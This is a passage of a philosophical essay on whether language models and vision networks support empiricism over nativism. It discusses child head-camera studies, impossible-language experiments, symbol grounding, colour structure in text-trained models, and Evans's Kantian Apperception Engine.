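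One network turned video frames into lists of numbers, and another did the same for the words. Training made the lists for a frame and an utterance more similar if the two had occurred at the same time, and less similar if they had not. The researchers then gave the system a word and four pictures from the child's surroundings. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 66.7%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the system did worse on things whose appearance varies a lot, such as toys. On pictures of single objects against a white background, unlike anything in the video, it scored only about 35%.

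This is some of the best evidence that a general mechanism can learn a first vocabulary from a child's own experience. The system had much less experience than the child, although people had helped it by transcribing the speech into separate words. But it learned mainly names for visible things, and nativists about grammar never denied that children learn such names by hearing them. In 2025 Xueyi Ke and colleagues found units in the same system that respond to kinds of object whose names were not in its vocabulary, so it had formed some visual categories without words for them.

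In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks, without language or labels, on about 200 hours of head-camera video from one child. On standard vision tests, the best ones averaged 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They had learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects, but were less focused on objects than networks trained on all of ImageNet. Other networks, trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture, got the rough outline and colour of an object right but not the finer details. Video from two other children gave similar results.

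In 2024, Bria Long and colleagues released a larger collection, BabyView, with 493 hours of video recorded by children between six months and five years old. Networks improved when trained on more of it, but still did worse than networks trained on carefully chosen pictures. Two hundred hours is only a few weeks of a child's waking life, so these experiments cannot show what a network would learn from several years of it. A child also picks things up and turns them over because she wants to see them, whereas the network learns only from a recording of what she did.

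### Languages that people could not learn

Some linguists reject language models as models of people for the opposite reason, that they learn too much. Andrea Moro, Matteo Greco and Stefano Cappa argued in 2023 that a major discovery of modern linguistics is that there are impossible languages, which people could in principle use to communicate but children could not acquire naturally. One such language might form negatives by putting "not" after the third word of every sentence. If a network learns this language as easily as English, its success with English doesn't help explain why human languages are as they are.

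Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on altered English text. In some versions they shuffled or reversed the words. In another they removed verb endings and put a marker for singular or plural four words after the verb. Richard Futrell and Mahowald, one of Kallini's co-authors, stress in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that every altered language was harder for the models than English.

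Randomly shuffled text is a weaker test than the marker placed four words after the verb. Shuffling destroys patterns that any learner could use, so we would expect the shuffled text to be harder to predict, whereas the marker follows a rule as regular as the English one.

Later experiments had mixed results. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that GPT-2 learned natural English best and reversed English worst. But a rule that placed the negative according to whether the number of words was odd or even made almost no difference on the more realistic of their two datasets. An older type of network showed little preference. They trained each model only once, so these results could partly be due to chance. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues compared twelve real languages with altered versions of them and found that GPT-2 could largely, though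 not perfectly, tell the two groups apart. The same year Imry Ziv and colleagues tested more languages and more kinds of alteration than Kallini had, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version as easily as the real one.

So networks do not learn every pattern equally well, but their preference for human-like languages is weak and depends on how the language is altered and which network is tested. People may also be less restricted than the argument assumes. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which adults learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian.

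### A better model of people, a worse proof

Dupre points out that defenders of language models have conflicting aims. A network that prefers human-like languages is a better model of a person. But proving that a learner can do without innate linguistic biases requires a network that lacks them, and a preference for human-like languages looks like such a bias.

Futrell and Mahowald see no conflict here, because a bias can suit language without being specific to it. One of their examples is a preference for patterns in which items that help predict each other are close together. Human languages do tend to keep related words close, but the same preference would be useful for many other tasks. They accept that some human biases may be innate and even specific to language, and deny only that these must be strict limits on which grammars a child can consider.

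This reply suits a moderate empiricist, but its defenders have to show for each bias that it is not specific to language. Engineers designed the transformer for translation, so it might have a built-in bias toward grammar. The same design also works well on images, which makes this less likely but does not rule out that some detail of it suits language in particular.

*Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) examines a bias whose origin is still open. English speakers say "these two dogs" and never "two these dogs". In about 82% of a sample of 576 languages, the words in such phrases follow an order that reflects their meaning, with the adjective closest to the noun, then the number, then "these" or "those". People who learn an invented language from phrases with only one of these words beside the noun tend to choose this kind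 of order when they first have to combine two, even if their own language doesn't follow it.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld put language models in a similar position. They took 100 million words of Wikipedia and rewrote every phrase that had two or more of these words before or after a noun, so that only one remained. Models of three sizes, trained on this text, still gave the normal English order a higher probability in 70% to 76% of the test items. How closely a word was associated with a particular noun predicted the models' choices hardly better than a coin toss. This is evidence against the explanation that the models put adjectives closer to the noun than numbers because adjectives are more closely associated with particular nouns.

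The models therefore developed the preference without direct evidence for it, but it is unclear whether the preference came from a bias in the network or from some other pattern in the text. The models' preference was strongest for phrases like "these two dogs", whereas people's is usually strongest for phrases like "these fluffy dogs".

### Same sentences, different grammar

Dupre's most basic objection would apply even to a model that passed every test after training on only as many words as a child encounters. Arguments from the poverty of the stimulus concern what people *know* about their language, which linguists call competence, rather than what they say, which is performance. Two systems can produce the same sentences from different knowledge. A toy example in Dupre's *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny* (2021) illustrates this, though he uses it to contrast learning with innate guidance.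 One system looks for the pattern in a string of letters and continues it, while the other repeats the first letter. They produce the same output when given "aaaaaa" but different outputs when given "ababab".

Careful testing could expose a difference like that one. But Dupre gives a reason to expect differences in the grammar itself. What people say and write depends on their grammar, but also on their memory, beliefs, what they want from the listener, and much else. A language model finds a compact way to predict the combined result, and the most compact way need not represent the grammar as a separate part, just as a good traffic forecast need not include the highway code.

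The objection is strong against anyone who infers a shared grammar from matching sentences alone. But children hear the same mixture, since nobody speaks pure grammar to them. If they can extract a separate grammar from it, the mixture alone can't prevent a network from doing so. A nativist will answer that children succeed because they already know what to look for, but the argument was meant to establish that claim. Steven Piantadosi goes further and doubts that people have the kind of separate grammar that linguists describe. On his view, language models are now the best theory of human language, and the nativist argument starts from a false account of what children learn. He would then need another explanation of the facts that led linguists to posit such grammars, such as the ban on "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"

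Researchers can also look for the grammar inside the model. In *probing* studies, they train a second, simpler system to read a property such as singular or plural from the model's internal activity. In *interventions*, they change that activity and see whether the model's choice of verb changes. If it does, the model was using the information, not just containing it. Futrell and Mahowald cite such experiments as evidence that language models represent hierarchical structure, and that some of what they represent is shared between languages. They also concede that these representations do not always generalise as people's do.

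## Whether a model trained on text learns from experience

Empiricists who cite language models as evidence for their view assume that training text counts as experience. But Locke and Hume traced our ideas to sensation and to the mind's awareness of its own workings, and a model trained only on text has never seen or touched anything. If such a model has the concept of a colour, it may have acquired that concept in a way that Locke and Hume thought impossible.

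### The blind man and scarlet

Locke told of a blind man who had long puzzled over visible things, with the help of books and friends, and who announced that he now understood what scarlet was. He said it was like the sound of a trumpet. For Locke this showed that words cannot give anyone a simple idea, such as a colour or a taste, that the senses have not supplied. Words can convey a complex idea, but only to someone who already has the simple ideas it consists of. A description can teach a blind man what a statue is, because he knows shapes by touch, but not what a painting is.

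Hume held that people born blind or deaf lack the ideas of colour or sound as well as the sensations, and that nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of pineapple without having tasted one. His one exception, the missing shade of blue, doesn't apply to a model trained on text, because the person in his example has seen the neighbouring shades.

By this standard a language model is worse off than the blind man, who could at least hear the trumpet. Yet he had found a real relation when he compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet, because scarlet is vivid among colours much as a trumpet is among sounds. A language model can find many such relations, and much of the dispute is about how far finding them amounts to having the concept.

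### Words that lead only to words

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave Locke's point its modern form, the *symbol grounding problem*. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of a language she doesn't know finds only more words she doesn't know. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, Harnad proposed to solve this problem by having us first learn to sort what we sense into categories. The names of these categories become elementary symbols, and we combine them to build the rest of language. He expected neural networks to do the sorting, a role close to the one Buckner gives convolutional networks.

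Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, applies the argument to ChatGPT. He and his colleagues had treated a dictionary as a network, linking each word to the words it helps define, and found that the smallest set of words needed to define all the others contained only about 1,000. A person who had learned those 1,000 through her senses could in principle learn the rest by reading. ChatGPT has learned none of them that way. It can teach a reader what an apple is if she already knows what "round", "red" and "fruit" refer to, but Harnad thinks that its own words, like a dictionary's, depend entirely on the experience of the people who wrote them.

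*Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* points out that children, unlike models trained on text, learn their first words in surroundings they share with other speakers, so they connect "water" with water before they can talk about unicorns or justice.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) replies that a lack of senses limits what a being can think about but does not prevent it from thinking. He imagines a thinker without any senses that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. The concepts *two*, *and* and *cause* don't seem to depend on any particular sense. Chalmers concedes that this thinker could not fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *walking*. His example refutes the claim that all thought requires sensation, but Locke did not quite claim that. He held that we also get ideas, including that of number,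 by observing our own thoughts, so a thinker that could observe its thoughts might still fit his theory.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton raised a different objection in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*. For Sutton, experience is what happens to a learner during its life, as it acts, sees what follows and adjusts. He argues that a language model learns instead from examples of what people said in some situation. It has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one reply better than another, and it does not learn from how the other person responds.

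Patel answered that predicting the next word is a goal, and that the model corrects itself when its prediction is wrong. Sutton replied that a goal has to involve changing the world, and that predicting words doesn't influence which words come next. Sutton is right about this difference, but he goes too far in saying that language models have no ground truth. In training, each prediction is checked against the actual next word in the text, although this can't establish whether the writer was right about the world.

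Sutton's definition of experience is also more demanding than the classical one. Locke thought that the mind is passive when it receives simple ideas. A child cannot move the stars, but Locke would still have said that she learns about them from experience when she watches them. A learner that only watches may miss a lot, especially about causes, but an empiricist can still say that it has experience.

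### Text as testimony

People also learn much from testimony. Nobody alive has met Julius Caesar, and what we know of him comes from reports that go back to people who did. On one view, training text is likewise a vast record of other people's experience. The world affected the writers' senses, the writers produced the text, and the text shaped the model's weights.

Some philosophers argue that this chain is enough for a model's words to refer to things. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the argument to Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers through a history of use that goes back to when someone first gave it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen compare a logic student who writes that Peano proved the incompleteness theorem with an ant that happens to trace the same sentence in the sand. Gödel proved the theorem, so the student is wrong, but his sentence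 is still about Peano, whereas the ant's marks aren't about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model is more like the student, provided it belongs to our linguistic community. Critics reply that the student intends to use the name as others do, and that a model may have no such intention.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't answer Locke. The blind man also referred to scarlet when he compared it to a trumpet, since otherwise his remark would not have been about a colour, but he didn't understand what he was referring to.

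A better defence of the testimony view is that a learner can recover the structure of a thing from records of it. Othello-GPT, for example, is a transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from transcripts of games alone. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity, and when they changed that activity to flip the colour of a piece, the model's next move was legal on the altered board. Later studies suggested that the model relied on many local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent picture of the game. Othello is also an easy case, because a list of moves completely determines the position, which no collection of texts does for the world it describes.

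In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) proposes a way for models to recover causes from text. Suppose many stories mention someone striking a match. The match is wet in some stories and dry in others, and the weather and the colour of the box vary too. If the match lights only when it is dry, whatever else changes, training will make the model's prediction of whether it lights depend on dryness and not on the colour of the box. Pietsch compares this to an experimenter who varies one circumstance at a time, and he holds that what the model learns will correspond to the world if the text is well chosen.

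Unlike an experimenter, a model trained on text can't decide what to vary and has to rely on what writers chose to mention. People have more reason to mention that a sheep is black than that it is white. Text is still good evidence about the world, but it is biased towards what people found worth saying, and it contains their mistakes.

### Tokens as sensations

One could also say that text is the part of the world that a language model encounters. Chalmers lists three things we associate with a sense: input from outside, felt experience, and a picture-like form of representation. If any one of them is enough, reading tokens counts as a sense, and a language model would be an ordinary empiricist learner with an unusual sense.

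In his discussion of scarlet, Locke held that a word, considered as a sound, can directly give us only the idea of that sound. This suggests a difficulty for the view that tokens are a model's sensations, since the ideas a model gets from them would in the first place be ideas of text. A model that learns that "fever" often follows "scarlet" has learned something about text from experience. It learns about the illness only because the writers' words depended on real cases of it. The view of tokens as sensations therefore needs the testimony view to explain how a model learns about anything except text. The two views are compatible, since someone reading about Rome both sees ink and learns about Rome.

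The Chinese philosopher Xu Yingjin (2025) accepts the comparison between tokens and sensations but thinks it exposes a flaw in both Hume's theory and language models. In *Reflections on the Empiricist Assumption of Large Language Models*, Xu treats tokens as the digital counterpart of Hume's impressions, and word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, as the counterpart of his ideas. Xu draws on the Japanese philosopher Miki Kiyoshi (1897–1945), who thought the British empiricists had too thin a notion of experience. In Miki's view, experience connects a person with the things around her and extends over time, as when we hear a melody and not a series of separate notes. It also changes with practice. A skilled worker perceives her materials differently from a beginner, but Hume's habits only strengthen the links between elements that stay the same.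 Miki attributed the unity of experience to imagination, which joins what we sense to what we understand and feel. Xu complains that Long, in defending empiricism about AI, answers only nativists and ignores critics like Miki.

Xu is right that refuting nativism would not settle what experience is. His description of language models is less convincing. A token's representation is fixed only when it enters the network. As Millière and Buckner note, attention then adapts it to the context, so "bank" comes to have different representations in sentences about rivers and about loans. Xu also argues that averaging over text cannot produce reasoning that goes beyond existing data, but language models' success with Olympiad problems counts against this. He is more convincing when he argues that words get their meaning from people who use them for a purpose in a particular situation, and that a model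 that only predicts text is in no such situation.

### How much text reveals about colour

Colour is a good test of the testimony view because Locke thought words could convey nothing of it. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared text-only models' representations of colour terms with CIELAB, a standard three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. One way to compare such spaces is to check whether the pairs of colours that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other. The models' representations partly matched CIELAB, and larger models matched it better.

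A stricter method ignores the names of the colours and uses only the distances between them. Suppose people place red and orange 2 units apart, orange and blue 7, and red and blue 8. A model has three unlabelled points, with *a* and *b* 7 units apart, *b* and *c* 2, and *a* and *c* 8. The distances match only if *a* is blue, *b* is orange and *c* is red. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) applied this method to judgements of similarity among 93 colours. GPT-4's judgements aligned very well with those of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's aligned less well.

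Two features of such studies weaken the evidence. GPT-4's training included images, so its success does not show what a model can learn from text alone. Researchers also often identify colours by computer codes that give the amounts of red, green and blue, so a model can calculate some similarities directly. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) adds that earlier comparisons did not combine all the features of human colour categories, which overlap and include some colours that are better examples than others.

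Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick asked in 2022 whether a model could connect such a structure to something outside ordinary language. They showed GPT-3 what "left" meant in a small grid made of text characters and then tested it on "right", and they did the same with colour names and numerical colour codes. The largest model generalised to some words it had not been shown, while smaller models did poorly. The largest model could also adapt when the researchers rotated the whole space, which it could not have done by recalling the usual pairings alone. The test still took place in text, but it suggests that a model that has learned how colours are related needs only a few examples to match their names to codes.

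None of this gives the model the qualities themselves. Even a perfect match would show only where scarlet belongs among the colours. If red and blue were both exactly 5 units from orange, we could swap them without changing any distance, so we could not work out which was which from distances alone. Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person as a marigold looks to another, without either of them ever finding out.

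People can also learn how colours relate to one another without having all the corresponding sensations. In 1992 Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked people to judge the similarity of colours, sometimes from samples and sometimes from names alone. Some people with red-green colour blindness judged the names much as others did, although they could not see the corresponding differences between the samples. Locke was therefore right that words do not supply the sensation, but he underestimated how much they can convey about it.

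### Do text and images lead to the same representations?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared representation of reality. To test it, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they compared the ten other pictures that the vision model placed closest to it with the ten other captions that the language model placed closest to its caption, and counted the matches. Better language models had more matches with vision models.

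The highest agreement was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. With 1,024 pictures, chance would give about 10 in 1,023, or 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. They also acknowledged that some information may not transfer at all, since no description fully conveys what it is like to watch a total eclipse.

In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence that the overall shape of the representations was converging, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. Agreement about neighbours is also easier to reach in a small collection. If a thousand pictures include only one lemur, two models can agree by placing it near the monkeys, but among a million pictures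 they would have to agree about which lemurs are closest to each other.

The shared structure might come from people as much as from the world, because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about. Still, whether all networks will end up with one representation matters less to an empiricist than whether text carries some of the structure that vision reveals, and there is good evidence that it does.

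### Adding images

Cameras give a model input that no writer has put into words. Engineers have often succeeded in teaching a system to talk before it learns to see, although Harnad's principle that grounding always starts from the senses suggests the opposite order. In a 2023 study, Jack Merullo, Pavlick and colleagues took a language model trained on text and a separate vision network, froze the weights of both, and trained only a single linear layer to turn the vision network's output into input for the language model. The language model could then describe pictures and answer questions about them. This worked to some extent even with a vision network trained without words. That network passed on properties such as an animal's size about as well as the other vision networks in the study, but was worse at telling a hippo from an elephant. The language model did not have to relearn its concepts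 from scratch, though Harnad could say that its words became grounded only when the pictures arrived.

Adding images makes less difference to some tasks than Locke would have expected. Chalmers notes that the versions of GPT-4 with and without images got similar scores on standardised exams. In 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgements of colour similarity matched people's well whether it received colour samples or only descriptions. Training on images does let a model apply "scarlet" to things nobody has described, which Locke's blind man could not do. Whether the model experiences anything when it sees scarlet is a separate question.

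Millière and Buckner go further and argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. On the account they favour, a representation must carry information about something, affect what the system does, and have the function of carrying that information, so that it can be wrong. Training a model to predict words may give its internal states only the function of tracking words. But developers also train models to give answers that people judge accurate, and Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can select for states that track facts. Their argument has a weakness, because human judges reward what they believe is accurate, so this training also depends on testimony.

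### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want to replace human judgements with rewards from the world. An expert can approve of health advice without knowing whether it will work, but a patient's sleep and resting heart rate show whether it did. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to operate in long streams of experience instead of short conversations, act directly on their surroundings, and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions.

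"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that a model trained only to imitate people will inherit their errors. A thousand years ago it would have explained physical events in religious terms, and three hundred years ago in Newtonian ones. People moved beyond each theory by making predictions and checking them. This is a strong argument that a whole community cannot get all its knowledge from testimony, but a weaker one about a single learner, because most people who accept modern physics have never done the experiments either.

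Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It learned by trial and error, with feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But its success is in mathematics, whose truths Hume classed as relations of ideas, distinct from matters of fact, which only experience can teach. Sutton similarly told Patel that mathematics is more like computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

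Agents built on language models are somewhat closer to what Sutton wants. They write programs, run them and read the error messages, and they operate computers through the same screens that people use. Developers also train them by rewarding success on tasks with checkable results. An error message results from the agent's own action rather than someone else's experience, so these agents learn partly from the consequences of what they do. Sutton's complaint that language models have no goal and no feedback applies to training on text but not to this later training. It still applies to most agents once they are in use, because their weights no longer change.

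Sutton also applies his "bitter lesson" to human text, which he considers the wrong place to start, but the most capable general-purpose agents so far have all started with text. Patel pointed out that people, too, depend on one another's knowledge. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to the trial and error that we share with other animals. Language-model agents instead learn mostly from an enormous amount of testimony, with a little trial and error added.

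## Kantian and rationalist readings of deep learning

A system can learn from text or video only if it has some way of organising the data. Moderate empiricists think that general faculties do the organising. Leibniz and Kant thought that the mind contributes more, and some researchers now similarly explain the success of AI systems by the structure the systems bring to their data.

### Veins in the marble

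Leibniz answered Locke's *Essay* point by point in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, finished around 1704 and published in 1765. He agreed that we would know nothing without the senses, but denied that the senses are enough. They show us only instances, and no number of instances proves that something must always be so. The Greeks and Romans had always seen day turn into night within twenty-four hours, but this doesn't happen near the North Pole. Mathematics contains truths that hold without exception, so Leibniz concluded that their proof must come from within the mind.

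Leibniz wrote that ideas are innate as inclinations or dispositions, so he did not mean that babies know geometry. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already mark out the figure of Hercules. A sculptor can carve any figure from uniform marble, but in the veined block Hercules is in a way innate, although it still takes work to expose and polish the veins.

An untrained network's design also biases it towards simple rules, but this bias is very general. The same transformer can learn English, Japanese or what cats look like, depending on the data, so nothing in it outlines any of them in advance. Starting weights like those McCoy and Griffiths prepared using thousands of artificial languages are closer to the veins in Leibniz's marble, because they suit one kind of task.

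Leibniz could reply that the ideas he called innate are very general ones, such as being, unity, substance and change, and don't include the idea of a cat or knowledge of English. He thought we find these general ideas by attending to ourselves, since each of us is one thing that lasts and changes. In this sense we are "innate to ourselves". Locke also allowed that we get ideas by observing our own minds, but he counted this as experience. Leibniz suspected that they hardly disagreed on this point.

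Leibniz's argument from necessary truths makes a substantive point. The network that Tarshish and colleagues tested on strings of As and Bs failed on long enough strings, much as Leibniz would have expected of a learner that only extends what it has seen. Yet AI systems that learned from examples now prove theorems about infinitely many cases. Leibniz can explain this because he distinguished what makes us think of a truth from what proves it. A system may learn from examples how to write proofs, but a finished proof doesn't rest on those examples. So his argument shows that experience does not *justify* mathematics. Moderate empiricists can accept that conclusion, as Hume did, because their view is about where ideas come from.

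### What Kant adds

Locke asked how we get ideas from experience. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant asked what a mind must contribute for it to experience objects and not just a stream of sensations.

Part of Kant's answer is that space and time are *forms of intuition*, where "intuition" means our immediate awareness of particular things. A child cannot get the idea of space by noticing that the cup is beside the plate, because she must already place them in space to notice this.

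Kant also held that we need twelve basic concepts, the *categories*, which include substance and cause. Suppose someone looks over a house from roof to ground and then watches a ship drift downstream. Both times, her perceptions come one after another. But she could have looked at the house from the ground up, whereas she could not have seen the ship downstream first. To see the ship's movement as a change in the world, and not just in where she is looking, she must treat the order of her perceptions as fixed by a rule, which for Kant means treating the change as having a cause. Hume had derived the idea of cause from repeatedly seeing one event follow another, but if Kant is right, seeing one event follow another already requires the concept of cause.

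P. F. Strawson objected that Kant's argument confuses two kinds of necessity. If the ship moved downstream and an observer watched it in the normal way, she had to see it upstream first. It does not follow that the ship had to move downstream. The objection is strong, but Kant's question remains, because a mind still needs some way to tell changes in the world from changes in its own point of view.

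We never see substance or cause as such, so Kant needed *schemata*, rules that link concepts to possible instances. The schema of substance is persistence through time, and the schema of cause is succession according to a rule.

### Schemata and networks that draw

Kant held that ordinary concepts have schemata too, and he returned to the example of the triangle. No single image fits the general concept of a triangle, so its schema is a rule for producing images of particular triangles. Similarly, the concept of a dog includes a rule by which the imagination can sketch a four-footed animal without being limited to any particular dog. Kant called this an art hidden in the depths of the soul, and he left its mechanism about as mysterious as Hume's magical faculty.

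The network that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained to draw chairs from descriptions does much of what Kant wanted a concept's rule to do. The network learned its rule, and whether it lacks anything as a result depends on the concept. It lacks very little for *dog* and *chair*, since Kant himself thought we derive such concepts from experience.

The gap is larger for *triangle*. Kant's rule, to enclose a space with three straight lines, can produce only triangles, and a geometer who follows it can prove things about every triangle. A trained generator may draw good triangles, but it does so because its training pictures were triangles, and its drawings prove nothing about other triangles. Kant would say that the rule for *cause* cannot be learned from experience, because the learner needs it to experience events at all. One way to examine that claim is to build Kant's categories into a machine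 and see how much they contribute.

### The Apperception Engine

*Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a program called the Apperception Engine. "Apperception" is Leibniz's term for assimilating what we sense into a unified whole. Richard Evans, who worked at DeepMind, developed the philosophy behind the program in his doctoral thesis. *Kant's Cognitive Architecture* (Evans, 2020) treats part of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* as a specification that a programmer can implement.

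The program receives a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a theory that explains them. In one example, there are two sensors, each either on or off, and some readings are missing:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Sensor b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

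One theory adds a third object, c, that no sensor measures. The three objects form a ring, and at each step b takes a's previous state, c takes b's, and a takes c's. If a and b start on and c starts off, then at step 2 a is off and b and c are on. At step 3, a and c are on and b is off. Both steps match the readings, and the pattern repeats from step 4. The theory also fills in every missing reading, with a off at step 5, b off at step 9, and both on at steps 1 and 10.

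Other theories fit too, so the program prefers the one with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost} = |I| + \sum_{r \in R} (n_r + 1)$$

Here $|I|$ is the number of starting facts, $R$ is the set of rules, and $n_r$ is the number of conditions in rule $r$. The ring theory has six starting facts (three states and three links) and two rules with two conditions each, so its total is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. The total is 16 for a theory with no hidden object, in which each sensor cycles through three internal states.

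A theory must also satisfy four conditions of unity, which Evans derives from Kant:

- A chain of relations connects every object to every other.
- Every property or relation belongs to a constraint, such as that each sensor is either on or off and never both.
- The facts at any one moment jointly respect these constraints.
- Causal rules lead from each moment to the next.

The language in which the program writes its theories also requires that objects persist and that rules apply to all objects of a type at all times. Evans had to decide how to interpret Kant on causes as well. The Kant scholar Béatrice Longuenesse thinks that to perceive a change we need only be committed to looking for a causal rule, while Michael Friedman thinks we must have one. Evans chose the stronger reading because a program could not predict anything from the mere assumption that some rule exists.

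### Scores, and what they measure

Evans and colleagues tested the program on five kinds of problem. There were 256 cellular automata (rings of 11 cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours), 30 rhythms and nursery tunes, and 30 letter sequences like those in intelligence tests. One of the hardest runs b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b, which makes sense once we divide it into threes. A further 20 problems combined light and touch sensors that responded to the same hidden objects, and in another 20 some moving objects hid others from view. An answer counted only if every missing value was right. The program solved 85% of the problems with two senses and 90% of those with hidden objects. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, give figures for rival methods on the other three:

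| Method | Cellular automata | Rhythms and tunes | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apperception Engine | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 29.2% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Simple neural network | 15.5% | 1.3% | 17.9% |
| Recurrent neural network | 3.3% | 0% | 18.7% |

The networks did so badly because each started from random weights and trained only on the one sequence it had to continue, which typically held less than 300 bits of information. Evans and colleagues call this the only fair comparison, since their program also saw one sequence at a time. The comparison fairly measures how much built-in structure helps a learner with almost no data, but it is little evidence of what networks can learn from long experience, which every person who takes an intelligence test has had. The claim that the program reached human level on letter sequences is also weak, because it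 rests on a study of 25 students who tried a dozen such problems, and because the program received the order of the alphabet in advance.

Evans and colleagues then removed the Kantian conditions to see which ones mattered. Without the second condition, which makes properties exclude one another, accuracy on the automata fell from 97.3% to 5.3%. This happened because a fact in the program's language stays true until an incompatible one replaces it. If no facts are incompatible, the fact that a cell is on persists even after the cell has gone off. The result shows that this program needs the condition, but not that every learner does.

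Removing the first condition, that everything be connected, lowered accuracy on the automata only to 95.7% and did not change it on rhythms and tunes. Evans and colleagues admit they had assumed this condition was useful "in deference to Kant".

They also prove that *every* sequence has some theory that meets all four conditions. One such theory memorises the sequence by giving each object a separate hidden state for each moment. Unity alone therefore cannot distinguish insight from rote learning, so the program also has to prefer short theories. Dropping the final search for the shortest theory did little harm except on rhythms and tunes, but the program still tried simpler kinds of theory first. The program's seven failures on the automata also show that unity is not enough, since each time it had found a unified theory that made the wrong prediction. These results are compatible with Kant's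 view, since he never thought that we could tell from the categories *which* causes are at work. But the program does rely heavily on a bias towards simplicity, which ordinary networks have too.

### Noise and raw images

The original program assumes that every reading is correct. Given twenty readings that were all the same except the third, it introduced three hidden states to count up to the exception. A more tolerant version allows a theory to get some readings wrong, with a penalty. This version still reached 88% accuracy when 30% of the readings were false, but it needed sequences of about 30 steps to become fully accurate on clean data, while the original needed 10.

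Both versions require someone to turn what the sensors register into symbols first. *Making sense of raw input* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2021) added a neural network to do this. The network is written as logical constraints, so that a single solver finds its weights and the theory together. The system can then use the theory to interpret an unclear image, as we use our knowledge of spelling to read a smudged letter. It learned from noisy pictures the rules of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse.

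Evans's system is very slow, and Evans reports that one Sokoban sequence of 17 pictures, each 20 by 20 pixels, took 48 hours. Its rules cannot have exceptions or involve chance, and they work in discrete steps, so the system could only roughly approximate flowing water. For many of the harder problems, Evans specified by hand which types of object and property the theory could use.

The result is a hybrid of a neural network and a logical system. Evans sees Kant's theory as a similar hybrid, because it joined empiricism to rationalism. He wants a hybrid because understanding "red" requires both recognising red things and working out what follows from a thing's being red, for example that it isn't blue all over. A parrot trained to say "red" has only the first ability, and Evans thought the same was true of neural networks, since a network that labels dogs cannot infer that dogs are mammals.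 This was a fair criticism of image classifiers, but general-purpose models now do both without a built-in logical language. The Apperception Engine still offers a theory that people can read and check, and it needs very little data to produce one.

### Structure inside ordinary networks

Others find the mind's structure in networks that nobody designed on Kantian lines. On this view, which might be called structural rationalism, networks succeed because their architecture, or the space of representations they learn, has the right relational form. Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) credit AI's advances to a new type of computation, "neurocompositional" computing, and not only to more data and computing power, as is usual. Its representations have parts that fill roles, as sentences do, but consist of continuous quantities. Convolutional networks have a limited form of this structure because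 they treat an image as patches in positions. Transformers have a richer form because attention can relate any token to any other according to what each contains.

Whether the structure is built into the architecture or learned by the network matters a great deal. To turn the list 16, 5, 40 into "forty, five, sixteen", a network must keep track of each number and its position. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues trained recurrent networks on similar tasks with lists of digits. They then replaced a network's internal code for a list with a sum of digit-and-position pairs, built by Smolensky's method of multiplying items by their roles. The rest of the network still produced the right answer, so the network had in effect learned to use such pairs without their being built in. For networks trained on ordinary sentences, however, an unordered collection of words approximated the internal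 codes almost as well as anything more structured.

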